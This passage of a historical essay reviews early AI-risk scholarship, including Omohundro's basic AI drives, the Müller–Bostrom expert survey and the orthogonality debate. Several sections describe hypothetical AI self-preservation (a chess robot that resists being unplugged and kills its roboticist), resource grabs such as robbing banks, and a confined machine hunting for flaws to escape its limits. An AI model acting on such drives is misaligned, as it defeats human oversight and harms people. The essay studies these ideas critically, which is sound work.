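Their remedy is to build a Friendly AI first. They recommend "differential intellectual progress", which means trying to advance research on AI safety faster than research on AI capabilities. They doubt the alternatives would be enough. A machine that only answered questions might be safer, for example, but other teams would probably be close behind with less careful designs.

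Hanson, who wrote the commentary, thought that artificial intelligence was almost beside the point. Over history, he argued, human power has grown, the growth has sped up, and values have changed faster whenever power grew faster. As people live through more change, they overlap with younger and more powerful generations whose values they dislike. To illustrate this, he rewrote a passage by Muehlhauser and Salamon so that it was about "descendants" instead of machines. (He was evidently working from a draft. In his version, humans can't negotiate because they have nothing to offer that the machines could not produce better themselves. In print, humans are in the position of chimpanzees or dolphins.)

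Hanson objected that Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted complete success in passing on values, which parents have always tried to do with modest success. He called this "value totalitarianism" because it would sacrifice growth for control of values, as political totalitarians sacrifice growth for control of politics. The approach would work only if AI with clearly written goals came early and was efficient, and if either every team chose good values or the first team to succeed stopped all the others. Hanson doubted that this was possible and distrusted the concentration of power it would need, but he conceded that the approach "deserves to be among the range of responses considered".

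Hanson is right that the worry doesn't depend on silicon, since a powerful biological successor with no interest in humans would be just as dangerous. But it matters how much values can change in a single step. Children have human brains and grow up among humans, so even a rebellious generation shares a great deal with its parents, whereas a machine that wanted only digits of pi would share nothing with them. Hanson's trends don't show that the two cases pose the same problem. In a footnote about Hanson's earlier commentary on Chalmers, Muehlhauser and Salamon give another difference, that conflict with machines might end the human species and not just particular peoples.

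Hanson's objection to the remedy is stronger. Muehlhauser and Salamon write that a Friendly AI with enough of a lead "could permanently prevent the creation of unsafe AIs". A machine that could do this would have the kind of power he worried about, and they say little about who would choose its values. His objection doesn't count against the orthogonality thesis and, if anything, relies on a version of it, because it concerns successors who are more capable than we are and want different things.

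### Bargaining with a machine

Itamar Arel, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee, thought conflict was inevitable if people built AI in the way he considered most promising. In *The Threat of a Reward-Driven Adversarial Artificial General Intelligence*, he proposes combining two methods. In deep learning, layers of simple units learn to represent what a machine observes. In reinforcement learning, the machine learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward.

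The usual formula for reinforcement learning discounts later rewards. If each step into the future reduces a reward's value by 10 per cent, a reward 50 steps away counts for about half of one per cent of its full value, so the machine will nearly ignore distant disasters. Arel prefers a formula in which the machine compares each reward *r* with *ρ*, a running average of its past rewards, and maximises the total of the differences:

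(*r*₁ − *ρ*₁) + (*r*₂ − *ρ*₂) + …, where *ρ*ₖ = (1 − *α*) × *ρ*ₖ₋₁ + *α* × *r*ₖ

Here *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how quickly the average catches up. If *α* is 0.1 and the reward rises permanently from 10 to 20, the differences are 9, 8.1, 7.29 and so on, shrinking towards zero as the pleasant surprise becomes normal. Arel concludes that such machines will always strive for more, will come to see humans as obstacles, and "will inevitably pose a danger to humanity".

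The formula does not support the word "inevitably". Each difference is a fixed multiple of the latest rise in the average, so the total depends only on where the average starts and ends. In the example, the differences add up to 90, which is nine times the rise from 10 to 20. If 20 is the highest reward the machine can get, gaining more power can't increase the total once it gets 20 every time. Arel's argument therefore works only if rewards have no upper limit. A machine at the limit would still have a reason to stop anyone from interfering with its rewards, but that is Omohundro's argument about self-preservation, which applies to contented machines as well as dissatisfied ones.

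In a commentary that opens with the question "Can't we just talk?", the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport doesn't discuss the equations but accuses Arel of assuming that intelligent machines must differ from humans in crucial respects. He compares this with Searle's claim that a computer can't understand Chinese because it only follows formal rules. If understanding requires links between symbols and the outside world, Rapaport says, a computer could have those links in the same way that people do. He argues that humans also try to maximise their well-being and are sometimes a danger to humanity, but they have found ways to reduce the danger and could give machines the same methods. He adds that a machine with general intelligence would need to use language and reason consciously, so people could hope to negotiate with it.

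Rapaport's objection is a good answer to Arel's claim that pursuing rewards is enough to make conflict inevitable, because humans pursue rewards and often live in peace. It is less convincing as reassurance, because a machine that can discuss a bargain may still have no reason to keep it. Humans keep bargains partly because they care about one another and partly because they can punish cheats, and a machine might not care and might be too strong to punish. Arel had made the point about strength himself, saying that people tolerate dangerous humans because every human has familiar physical limits. Rapaport's objection is best understood as a challenge to the convergence thesis, since he questions whether self-interest has to lead to conflict. He doesn't claim that a machine that can reason will have good values.

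Omohundro's chapter helps show when Rapaport would be right. He begins with the chess robot again, but adds an account of how agents would deal with each other. Fighting wastes resources on both sides, so two agents of roughly equal strength have reason to prefer peace. He also suggests ways to make theft pointless. An agent might store energy in a form that only it could use and delete the key if attacked, so that an attacker would do better to trade. But all this applies only within what he calls a stable band, because a much stronger agent can simply take what the other has. Negotiation therefore looks promising with a machine about as powerful as its human neighbours, but much less so with one that has gone through an intelligence explosion.

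Omohundro also tries to extend his argument about drives to machines too limited to be fully rational. He calculates that an agent with *S* possible sensations, *A* possible actions and *N* moments to act might need on the order of *N* × *S*^*N* × *A*^*N* steps to find the best action. With ten of each, that is 10^21 steps, and real agents face far more than ten possibilities. So he imagines a rational "shaper", such as a designer, who chooses the best program that will run on the available hardware. With almost no computing power, the best program always does the same thing. As computing power increases, the best program reacts to what it senses, then learns, then models the world, and finally redesigns itself. He argues that even simple systems will show the drives, as insects do when they dodge predators by reflex.

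This improves on the 2008 argument, in which a machine had to find and repair its own inconsistencies, because the shaper can now build in consistency. But it also weakens the case for expecting trouble. A shaped program serves the shaper's goals, so a designer who cared about other people would choose a program that left them alone. The chess robot robs people because its designer gave it a goal that mentions only chess, so much depends on whether designers can specify goals that take other people into account.

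### Writing down what people want

Omohundro illustrates the difficulty with a robot that robs people at cash machines. Its designers might give it a strong aversion to going within ten feet of one, but then it could rob people just over ten feet away. If they taught it that taking things by force was wrong, it might hire somebody else to do it. Each fix stops one kind of behaviour but leaves the robot's goal of getting money unchanged. Omohundro thinks it is much easier to describe what we want a machine to do than to anticipate everything we don't want.

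Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm make a more general case in *The Singularity and Machine Ethics*. They call their imagined machine a "superoptimizer", meaning only that it is extremely good at reaching its goals. They avoid the word "intelligence" because most people associate it with other virtues. Their example is J. Storrs Hall, an AI researcher who suggested that machines may be more moral than humans, citing as partial evidence that people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that this correlation probably has to do with human brains and societies, and is weak evidence about machines. This is a defence of the orthogonality thesis, though they don't use the name.

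They then ask readers to imagine a "Golem Genie", named after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly as its master says. The genie will return in 50 years and enforce a set of moral principles throughout the universe for ever. You have to supply the principles. If you fail, it will adopt the first consistent moral theory that anyone tells it. It is immensely powerful and takes everything literally, and Muehlhauser and Helm think that every familiar theory would lead it to do something terrible:

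- Told to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny minds, each repeating the most pleasant experience possible. If only human pleasure counted, it might alter our brains so that we found lying on the ground blissful.
- Told to minimise human suffering, it might kill everyone painlessly.
- Told to satisfy human desires, it would find that our desires are inconsistent and that one person's often conflict with another's. It might be easier to rewire everybody to want something simple.
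- Told to follow rules, it would get stuck when they conflicted. Even the single rule "never harm a human" gives no guidance if every available action, including doing nothing, will harm someone.

The genie vividly shows that small omissions matter more as power increases. But the examples don't refute the moral theories. A determined hedonist could accept that a universe of tiny, happy minds would be best, and say that our dislike of it is a prejudice. Muehlhauser and Helm could reply that they are asking which theory would produce a universe we want, not which theory is true. The genie's literalness could also mislead readers, because a very intelligent machine would presumably understand what its makers had meant. The problem would be that they had given it a different goal, and understanding what they meant wouldn't change that goal.

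Muehlhauser and Helm recommend ideal preference theories, which define value, roughly, as what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. One attraction is that a machine could not satisfy such preferences by rewiring people, as long as its goal referred to what they would have wanted before the rewiring. It is less clear that these theories avoid the other problems, since two well-informed people may still want incompatible things, and somebody has to decide what counts as thinking more clearly.

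Omohundro responded to the same difficulty by putting off solving it. Under his "Safe-AI Scaffolding" strategy, engineers would begin with machines that could run only on certain hardware, for a fixed time and with a fixed supply of energy. Mathematical proofs would show that a machine was very unlikely to break these limits. People would then use the limited machines to help design more powerful ones and to study open questions in ethics. Omohundro admits that a proof is only as good as its model of the hardware, and that a machine trying to escape would look for mistakes in the model. He therefore also wants the machines to have no motive to break the limits. The plan also takes time, and a less patient team might not wait, which is the problem Muehlhauser and Salamon saw with machines that only answer questions.

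Colin Allen thought that Yudkowsky's chapter, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, had too little engineering in it, and his commentary is harsher than Hanson's or Rapaport's. Allen had already said in *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011) that he was sceptical about the singularity and that machines capable of following moral principles still seemed remote. In the commentary, he agrees that designers should choose the right target and shouldn't assume that a system will work outside the conditions in which they tested it, but he compares this to a stockbroker's advice to "buy low, sell high", because it doesn't explain how.

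Allen complained that Yudkowsky cited nothing more recent than 2004, although other researchers had since proposed specific designs for well-behaved machines. The reference list confirms the 2004 cutoff. The 14-page chapter was largely old work, similar to one that Yudkowsky had drafted in 2006 and published in 2008. Readers in 2012 could fairly expect Yudkowsky to say whether any of the newer designs were promising. This is probably Allen's most damaging point, because machine ethicists were working on a problem close to Yudkowsky's and he had not engaged with their work.

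He was also tired of the story about the neural network that learned to recognise cloudy days instead of tanks, which he remembered hearing more than 25 years before. If the lesson was not to rely on backpropagation, the standard method of training such networks, he said it was hardly news. But Yudkowsky had used the story in an earlier blog post, *Magical Categories*, to illustrate a problem for the whole field of AI, which is that a machine may fail if its real tasks differ even slightly from the examples it learned from. A different training method wouldn't by itself remove this problem.

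Allen then asked why, if Bayesian probability theory is enough for a machine to discover the orbits of the planets, it shouldn't also be enough for one to discover how to be "nice". Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter suggests an answer: observations can correct a machine's beliefs but can't give it a purpose. A moral realist might object that a good enough reasoner would discover what is worth aiming at. Allen did not argue for this view. He asked the question to show that Yudkowsky had left something out, and an answer to it would have been worth printing.

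Allen's main objection was that Yudkowsky asked readers to "flash forward" to a superhumanly intelligent machine without explaining how anyone would build it. Engineers, he pointed out, modify, test and refine existing designs rather than starting from scratch with only a goal. The risks may depend on which designs they start from. A machine that reasons explicitly from principles will probably fail in different ways from one that learns its behaviour from the bottom up, and superhuman AI developed from self-driving cars might be dangerous in different ways from AI developed from military robots.

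Muehlhauser and Salamon would say that some conclusions hold for every route, since a machine of any design has reason to protect itself and its goals. But they can't rely on this entirely, because they also point out that a simulated brain, or a program produced by artificial evolution, may have no obvious place for a designer to write in a goal. The route therefore affects whether people can make the machine safe, even if the convergence thesis applies to every route. Allen was right about this, though his complaint applies less to Omohundro, who described particular kinds of program and a way of testing them.

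### The sceptics and the reviews

Hanson, Rapaport and Allen raised very different objections, but none denied that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal. Rapaport came closest to disputing the convergence thesis. Hanson objected to the politics of the proposed solution, and Allen to the lack of practical detail about possible future machines.

Most of Part IV is about whether a singularity would happen at all. The futurist Theodore Modis claimed that technologies follow S-shaped curves, which look exponential for a while and then level off. Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti thought progress was already slowing, while Diane Proudfoot and, separately, Selmer Bringsjord and his co-authors likened belief in the singularity to religion. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson accepted that change was accelerating but saw no reason to think the next leap would matter more than earlier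 ones. A panel of the main American society for AI research was also sceptical in its report, both about an intelligence explosion and about humans losing control of their machines. As the editors summarise them, these objections concern the speed or likelihood of the change, and a slower change could still end with machines that had the wrong goals.

Much of the published praise came from people with an interest in the subject. The publisher's page for *Singularity Hypotheses* quotes Marcus Hutter, who welcomed the singularity as finally a "socially, philosophically, and scientifically acceptable topic". He had contributed to the symposium on Chalmers, and Muehlhauser and Salamon thank him for comments on their chapter. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who works on the ethics of technology, thought the commentaries kept the discussion honest. David Wood of the London Futurists saw the beginnings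 of a new field but mentioned its "present-day immaturity". The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey liked that sceptics had a whole section instead of a token chapter. He regretted only that nobody had asked whether the necessary kind of self-improvement might be provably impossible.

The journal *Minds and Machines*, which had published Bostrom's article, printed a four-page review of the volume by Nazaretyan (2014), also titled *Singularity Hypotheses*. The review's only two references are Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and Nazaretyan's own Russian book on history and global forecasting. He cited neither Bostrom nor Omohundro, which suggests that he was more interested in the volume's claims about accelerating history than in its arguments about the goals machines would have.

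## The Oxford conferences and the JETAI risk issue, 2012–2015

The conference on the "Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence", or AGI-Impacts, took place at St Anne's College, Oxford, on 10 and 11 December 2012. It was held jointly with the fifth annual meeting of researchers trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), the series at which Omohundro had presented his basic AI drives in 2008. Müller (2014) reports in *Risks of general artificial intelligence* that the AGI researchers initiated the connection, and that the vast majority of the roughly 150 people at their meeting also attended the one on risk.

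Bostrom and Müller were the academic organisers, with support from Stuart Armstrong, Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg, research fellows at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led the practical organisation. In the call for papers, the organisers asked which kinds of research people should avoid and how to stay rigorous in a field without experiments.

The organisers received 39 submissions and accepted 11 (28 per cent) after double-blind review. This was a harder test than in the earlier collections, whose editors had mostly chosen their authors in advance. Omohundro's paper, which became by far the most widely read, was not among the 11 because he and the security expert Bruce Schneier gave the keynote talks. Nine of the 13 contributions appeared in a 2014 issue of the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* (JETAI). These were Omohundro's paper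 and eight that had passed the double-blind review. Müller reviewed all nine again and ran them through plagiarism software.

Two of the nine papers had authors who had helped organise the conference. The journal received one of these, by Armstrong and colleagues, on 28 March 2013 and accepted it four weeks later. In *AI prediction case study 2*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, Armstrong wrote that tight deadlines had prevented the "ideal procedure" of presenting the work there first to get feedback.

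So many authors wrote about risks that Müller dropped "impacts" from the issue's title. Roman Yampolskiy, for example, asked how to stop a machine from satisfying its goal in a simple but useless way, and Sandberg asked whether a simulated laboratory animal could suffer. Miles Brundage examined the limits of machine ethics, and András Kornai argued that a sufficiently rational machine would come to understand morality.

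### From chess to robbing banks

In *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, Omohundro returned to his chess robot example and argued that military and commercial competition would push designers to build rational machines like it. In 2008 he had argued mainly that machines would make themselves rational. He posted excerpts from the preprint on his website in February 2013.

In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013), Omohundro uses Israel's Iron Dome missile defence as his example. The goal "Prevent incoming missiles from causing harm" is not enough for this system, because each interception uses two missiles that cost $50,000 apiece and may fail, and many of the incoming rockets will land harmlessly in fields. The system therefore has to compare the cost of firing with the expected harm it would prevent. If a rocket has a 1 per cent chance of doing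 $5 million of damage, the expected loss is $50,000, and it isn't worth spending $100,000 to stop it. A designer who wants the system to make such choices consistently will give it a utility function. Designers also have reason to take humans out of the decision, because speed matters. Omohundro expected very powerful autonomous systems "within the next decade or so".

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) describes a chess robot whose utility function rewards it for winning as many games as possible against good players. He argues that this gives it reason to avoid being unplugged. If it believes the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has reason to kill him, and nothing in its utility function counts against murder. More computing power would help it win, as would money for chess books and tutors, so it also has reason to break into computers and rob banks.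 Omohundro compares it to a "paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess".

The robot would also protect its goal, even from someone who only wanted it to play checkers too. But Omohundro thought agents might accept changes to their goals under pressure. A bankrupt machine might take money to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated one might give up some of its goals to keep the rest.

The step from wanting money to robbing a bank also assumes that the robot expects to get away with it, so Omohundro's conclusion is most convincing for a robot that nobody can catch. A robot that expected the police to catch it and switch it off would do better to earn the money, even if it cared only about chess. Omohundro partly accepts this, since he recommends laws and enforcement as well as cooperative goals, and notes that laws usually keep human sociopaths in check.

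*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, offers a different objection. A chess program searches only among chess moves, so it will never find a plan to rob a bank. One could give it a wider range of actions, but then the premise would already contain the conclusion. For example, if a military drone that can identify and kill people were taught chess, it would be no surprise if it killed its opponent.

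This is a good reply to anyone who fears ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro was describing a robot that can hire a tutor. He meant his Iron Dome example to show why people would give machines wide powers to act. The drone example even supports his argument, because the drone's combination of a harmless goal and a wide choice of actions makes it dangerous.

Omohundro also argued that harmful machines would be easier to design than safe ones. Once designs for powerful systems were widely available, a simple change to the utility function could make one destructive. He listed seven kinds of harmful system, from the "sloppy", whose designers meant well, to the "sadoprolific", which create as many other systems as possible to thwart them. Safe systems would be at a disadvantage in a fight because they would have to obey constraints. He credited Bostrom with the idea that people might be able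 to bargain with a destructive machine whose survival was uncertain. The machine could agree to leave a protected zone alone in return for a better chance of destroying some things.

His main remedy was still a series of limited machines with mathematical proofs of safety, but he acknowledged the limits of such proofs. He cited a trick described by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the UNIX operating system. Thompson showed how to alter a compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run, so that it would add a secret way into UNIX and copy the trick into later versions of itself. The security hole would remain even if someone proved that all the source code was correct.

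### Marking famous predictions

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, asked how far anyone should trust claims like Omohundro's. They restated predictions so that events could prove them wrong, identified hidden assumptions, and used evidence where there was any. Where a prediction relied on expert judgment, they asked whether experts do that kind of task well. Experts tend to do better when they get quick feedback and can break a problem into parts. AI forecasters get almost no feedback, because nobody has yet built the machine they are forecasting.

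Predictions of when AI would arrive were as poor as this suggests. Among 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, experts disagreed with one another about as much as non-experts did. After Armstrong and colleagues excluded dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. Over a third of all the predictions, whenever they were made, put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away.

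They then examined five well-known cases. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference came from leading experts with a careful plan and ought to have looked reliable at the time, but it was badly wrong about how hard the work would be. Dreyfus had no expertise in AI, yet in 1965 he correctly predicted, often for the right reasons, that optimism about the field would fade. However, he wrongly suggested that computers were already close to their limits. Searle's Chinese room is not a forecast, but they drew from it the prediction that AI built on symbols with suggestive labels would fail, and they thought this had come true.

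Nine volunteers assessed 172 statements that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2009. They rated 42 per cent true or weakly true, which Armstrong and colleagues found impressive for such specific claims. Kurzweil himself had counted 102 out of 108 as correct in one review and 127 out of 147 in another. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his model of steadily improving computers deserved more trust than his judgment. Müller wrote in his editorial that the five predictions turned out to be "poor, especially the optimistic ones", which is harsher than the paper.

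The fifth case was Omohundro's 2008 paper. Armstrong and colleagues split his thesis into a weak claim, that AI of a generic design could develop the drives he described, and a strong one, that it very probably would. They called the weak claim "nearly certainly true", because protecting itself or gaining resources helps a machine achieve its original goal. The strong claim needed further assumptions that Omohundro had not defended.

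The first difficulty they raised for Omohundro's argument was that many people don't try to become more rational, and many turn down powerful careers. If an AI could have any motive that a human can, some AIs might be equally unambitious. Omohundro therefore has to assume either that intelligent machines would differ from these people or that the same people would become ambitious if they were much cleverer.

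They also doubted that a machine would turn itself into a maximiser of expected utility. Like Bostrom, they pointed out that inconsistency may do an agent little harm in practice. People buy overpriced extended warranties, but they don't lose money to the same trick again and again. A machine might also have a reason not to change. A maximiser sacrifices anything its utility function leaves out, and a machine that didn't fully understand its own values might leave out something it cared about.

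Finally, Omohundro's drives are dangerous only if they are strong enough to override everything else. Armstrong and colleagues thought this plausible for machines with simple goals, but unproven. They suggested treating his agent as a simplified model, like supply and demand curves in economics, that is useful even where it is wrong. Designers could then explain how their own machine differed from the model and whether the difference made it safer.

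This was probably the most careful criticism that Omohundro's argument had received by then, and it came from people who shared his concern. They were less careful when they counted the failure of critics as evidence for the danger. They wrote that whenever somebody proposed an easy way to make AI safe, the people warning of danger had been able to point out a flaw. But those people were hardly neutral judges, and refuting weak objections does little to support the strong claim.

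### The 2013 conference and the expert survey

Müller's second conference on the philosophy and theory of AI took place at St Antony's College, Oxford, on 21 and 22 September 2013. The keynote speakers included Dennett and Stuart Russell, co-author of the main AI textbook. Shortly before the conference, Dennett wrote on Twitter that he planned to catch up on the latest developments in AI, adding, "It's getting interesting again." Müller built his introduction to the conference volume around this remark. He attributed the new interest to a looser connection between AI and cognitive science and to growing concern about ethics.

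Risk was still a minor topic in the keynotes. PT-AI's *Programme Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (2013) has abstracts for Russell and five other keynote speakers, whose subjects include consciousness, robots that learn as children do, and an implant to restore memory. None of the abstracts mentions catastrophe. Russell spoke about "bounded optimality", the idea that a machine should make the best decisions its limited computing power allows. He had raised the question "what if we succeed?" at another conference that year.

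Müller presented his survey with Bostrom at noon on the second day, at the same time as a talk on Heidegger and the being of robots. They wanted to find out what experts really thought, since some people talked intensely about superintelligence while others ignored it or called it science fiction. They had sent a short questionnaire to four groups:

- participants in Müller's 2011 conference in Thessaloniki
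- participants in AGI-12 and AGI-Impacts
- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence
- the 100 most cited authors in AI

Müller and Bostrom received 170 replies, a response rate of 31 per cent. The main question was when there would be a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". According to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, the median respondent gave this a 10 per cent chance by 2022, a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. Müller reported the result less exactly in his 2014 editorial, describing the machine as one that "surpasses human ability in nearly all respects", which would be a much greater achievement than doing most jobs as well as a typical person.

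These dates leave out people who answered "never". According to the PT-AI conference website, 28 respondents, or 16.5 per cent, said there would never be a 90 per cent chance. Counting their answers as later than any date would move the median for 90 per cent from the middle of the dated answers to about three-fifths of the way through them. The median for an even chance would change little, because only seven people answered "never" to that question.

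Respondents also estimated how soon superintelligence would follow. The median estimates were a 10 per cent chance within two years and a 75 per cent chance within 30 years. The median 30-year estimate was 90 per cent among the AGI participants and 50 per cent among the most cited authors.

The figures for good and bad outcomes are harder to interpret. Müller wrote that 30 per cent of the experts thought the result would be bad or very bad for humanity. The website lists 15 per cent for "on balance bad" and 19 per cent for "extremely bad", but its five figures add up to 110 per cent. Scaled down to 100, the two bad outcomes come to 31 per cent, which is close to Müller's number. But the figures look like averages of the probabilities that respondents gave, rather than shares of respondents. If so, respondents on average saw about a three in ten chance of a bad outcome, and many of them may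 have expected a good one.

The survey's main weakness is its choice of groups. People who attend a conference on general AI are likely to think it is possible, and the AGI participants supplied over 40 per cent of the replies. Their response rate was also the highest, at 65 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the Greek association and 29 per cent for the 100 most cited authors. Experts who dismiss the subject may well have ignored the questionnaire, so the results could understate scepticism by a good deal.

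In their invitation to the survey, reproduced in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom warned that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion", and urged people to reply even if they thought the exercise misguided. The response fell well short of that. They also said that they would use the results in Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence*, which may have discouraged people who disagreed with him from replying. The survey is good evidence that some prominent AI researchers took the possibility seriously in 2013, but it doesn't show how many of them did.

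Later surveys have larger or more carefully chosen samples, but the answers depend heavily on the question. In a much larger survey in 2023, AI researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than respondents had said in 2022. But they gave an even chance that all occupations would be fully automatable only by 2116.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a standing panel that includes AI scientists, economists and people with a record of accurate forecasting. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming that it arrives before 2100. These dates are later than Müller and Bostrom's 2040, but experts haven't necessarily become more cautious, because the panel's AGI has to outperform nine in ten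 professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The machine in the older survey only had to match a typical worker in most jobs.

### An editor's doubts

Müller's editorial for the JETAI issue was unusually sceptical about its subject. He wrote that the term "singularity" was "now pretty much discredited in academic circles", except in Chalmers's article and the debate that followed. No contributor to the issue used it to describe the future of AI, and only one of the 39 submissions had it in a title or subtitle. He associated the term with Kurzweil, who he thought ignored the difficulties and risks of AI and equated intelligence with computing power. He also blamed it for amateurish and vitriolic exchanges, even among the commentaries in *Singularity Hypotheses*.

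The submissions are weaker evidence than Müller suggests, because his call for papers had used "superintelligent machines" and "AGI", and authors tend to use the organisers' terms. Dropping the word separated the arguments from Kurzweil's promises, but the idea remained. In the same editorial, Müller quotes Good on the ultraintelligent machine and repeats the argument that intelligent machines would speed up the development of AI.

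Müller argues that the risk is worth studying even if we don't believe that AI is on the right path. If there were a 3 per cent chance that your plane would crash, he says, you would get off. He thinks a similar chance of human extinction is reason enough to do the research.

The comparison is slightly too favourable, because getting off the plane removes the whole risk, while research might remove only a little of it. Even so, if research reduced a 3 per cent risk of extinction to 2.97 per cent, it would save, on average, 2.1 million of the seven billion people then alive. The 3 per cent figure is a bigger problem, because Müller offers it as an example rather than an estimate, and one could justify research into almost any imagined disaster by assuming a similar number. Like Chalmers's argument from a 1 per cent chance, Müller's argument supports paying some people to study the risk.

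He was less sure that they could find anything out. The usual proposals are to make a superintelligence friendly, to confine it, or to trust that it will be good. He points out that all of them assume an agent with goals, "rather like us". A superintelligence might instead have no goals, perhaps because it lacked consciousness, desires or a body. He adds that Dreyfus, Searle and more recent cognitive scientists have given reasons to think that AI is unlikely to develop into a full agent. He asks whether anything can have real goals, as opposed to a technical utility function, without being able to feel pleasure and pain. If nothing can, people would have to treat a machine with real goals ethically.

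The last question matters a great deal for how people should treat machines, but less for how dangerous machines are. Omohundro's argument about the robot requires only a utility function in the technical sense. Müller's broader doubt is more serious. If the most capable systems turned out not to choose actions by their expected results, the instrumental convergence thesis wouldn't apply to them, and he says it then isn't clear that we know anything about them.

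Müller feared that work on a machine whose design and arrival date were unknown, and which might be far cleverer than the people studying it, would look "more like theological speculation than like science or analytic philosophy". He defended the journal issue only by arguing that cautious progress was better than none.

### Downloads and a book

The publisher, Taylor & Francis, took a different tone in *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*, its press release about Omohundro's paper. The company warned readers that a chess computer "could be a very sore loser" and compared the danger to the plot of *The Terminator*. It also made the paper free to read. News sites in several languages covered the story, and Omohundro (2014), in *Autonomous Systems Paper and Media Interest*, credited the press release with making the paper the most downloaded in the journal's history.

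People had viewed or downloaded the issue's nine papers 21,356 times by 9 June 2015, according to the Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence's *Risks of General Artificial Intelligence* (2014) page. Omohundro's paper had 17,559 of those views, or 82 per cent. Sandberg's had 2,020, Armstrong and colleagues' 702 and Brundage's 526, and none of the other five reached 200. One index counted two citations of Omohundro's paper, no more than for Kornai's, which had 62 views. It was too early for many citations, but judging by these numbers, most of Omohundro's readers were probably not scholars writing about the subject. PhilArchive's *Citations of* page for the whole issue lists only three works, and Müller and Bostrom wrote two of them.

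The publishers nevertheless took the number of downloads as a sign of "significant interest" and suggested reissuing the papers as a book with some new material. *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) contains all nine papers, plus a chapter by Daniel Dewey on how to avoid disaster if AI improves very quickly and one by Mark Bishop, who denies that superintelligent machines are a threat. Müller calls it the first edited volume on the risks of AI, which is true only if the earlier *Singularity Hypotheses*, with its section on the values of future machines, is not counted as one.

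By then AI risk was much better known. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had appeared, and Stephen Hawking had joined Russell and others in publicly warning about it. The current and past presidents of the main association of AI researchers had replied that doomsday scenarios were closer to science fiction than to fact, but also urged their colleagues to study the risks.

In a new editorial for *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2016) describes a divide between people who work on the "normal ethics" of AI and those who work on existential risk. The new chapters illustrate this divide. Bishop thinks people should worry about dangers already on the way, such as military AI, while Dewey plans for an intelligence explosion. Müller complains that the existential-risk side ignores most of the philosophy of AI. He says Bostrom dismisses consciousness and mental content in a footnote of *Superintelligence*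 and never mentions theories that thinking depends on having a body. But Müller also thinks it's a mistake to stick to the traditional problems. He thinks Dreyfus was right that the history of AI is full of first steps that led nowhere, and Bostrom was right that failed predictions don't make AI impossible.

Müller advised the two sides to talk, because both could be wrong. The complaint about Bostrom is fair as a description, but Müller only suggests that the missing topics might change the conclusion, without explaining how.

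## The dispute over whether intelligence brings morality

In the same journal issue in which Omohundro's chess robot robbed banks, András Kornai argued that a machine able to reason well enough would have to respect other agents' rights. Whether intelligence brings morality with it is still in dispute. People on both sides have often run together three separate questions:

- Could a highly intelligent agent with bad goals exist?
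- Could people build one, and would they?
- Does grasping a moral truth move an agent to act on it?

The usual test case is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might know that killing people is wrong and kill them anyway, because the knowledge gave it no motive to stop. Even if moral knowledge motivated every agent that had it, the machine might never acquire any. The orthogonality thesis is only about whether such machines are possible, so a case for AI risk also needs a reason to think that people might build one. Most objections from moral philosophy, however, are about motivation.

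### Hume, Kant and machine values

When Chalmers turned to the values of machines in his 2010 article, he noted that he had so far assumed intelligence and value to be independent, a view he traced to David Hume. On this view, a system could value anything, however intelligent and rational it was. On the view he attributed to Immanuel Kant, some values are more rational than others. If intelligence goes with rationality, a very intelligent machine might then reject the values of the machines that designed it because it found those values irrational.

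Chalmers wrote that if Kant was right that a fully rational being is also fully moral, an intelligence explosion should bring a "morality explosion", and the resulting machines would be supermoral and presumably benign. It would then be harder for people to set the values of later machines, but those values might be better.

Chalmers saw several ways the Kantian view that intelligence brings morality could fail. A system might be intelligent without being rational, or Kant might have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality, which intelligence would not guarantee. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but said he couldn't be certain. He added in a footnote that there are certainly Humean designs for a mind, in which goals are independent of reasoning about both facts and means. Anyone who relies on the Kantian view therefore has to show that machines of this design could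 never become superintelligent, or that nobody will build them.

### Armstrong's defence

Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), tried to defend the orthogonality thesis without deciding between Hume and Kant. He set moral realism aside because philosophers disagree about what it means and no experiment can settle the matter. He thought which goals people could program into a machine was mainly an empirical question. Nobody expects a cruise missile's trigger to block the explosion because people will die, and he asked whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would behave differently.

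Armstrong admitted that the thesis is false taken literally, because of exceptions much like those Bostrom had listed. He therefore defended the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

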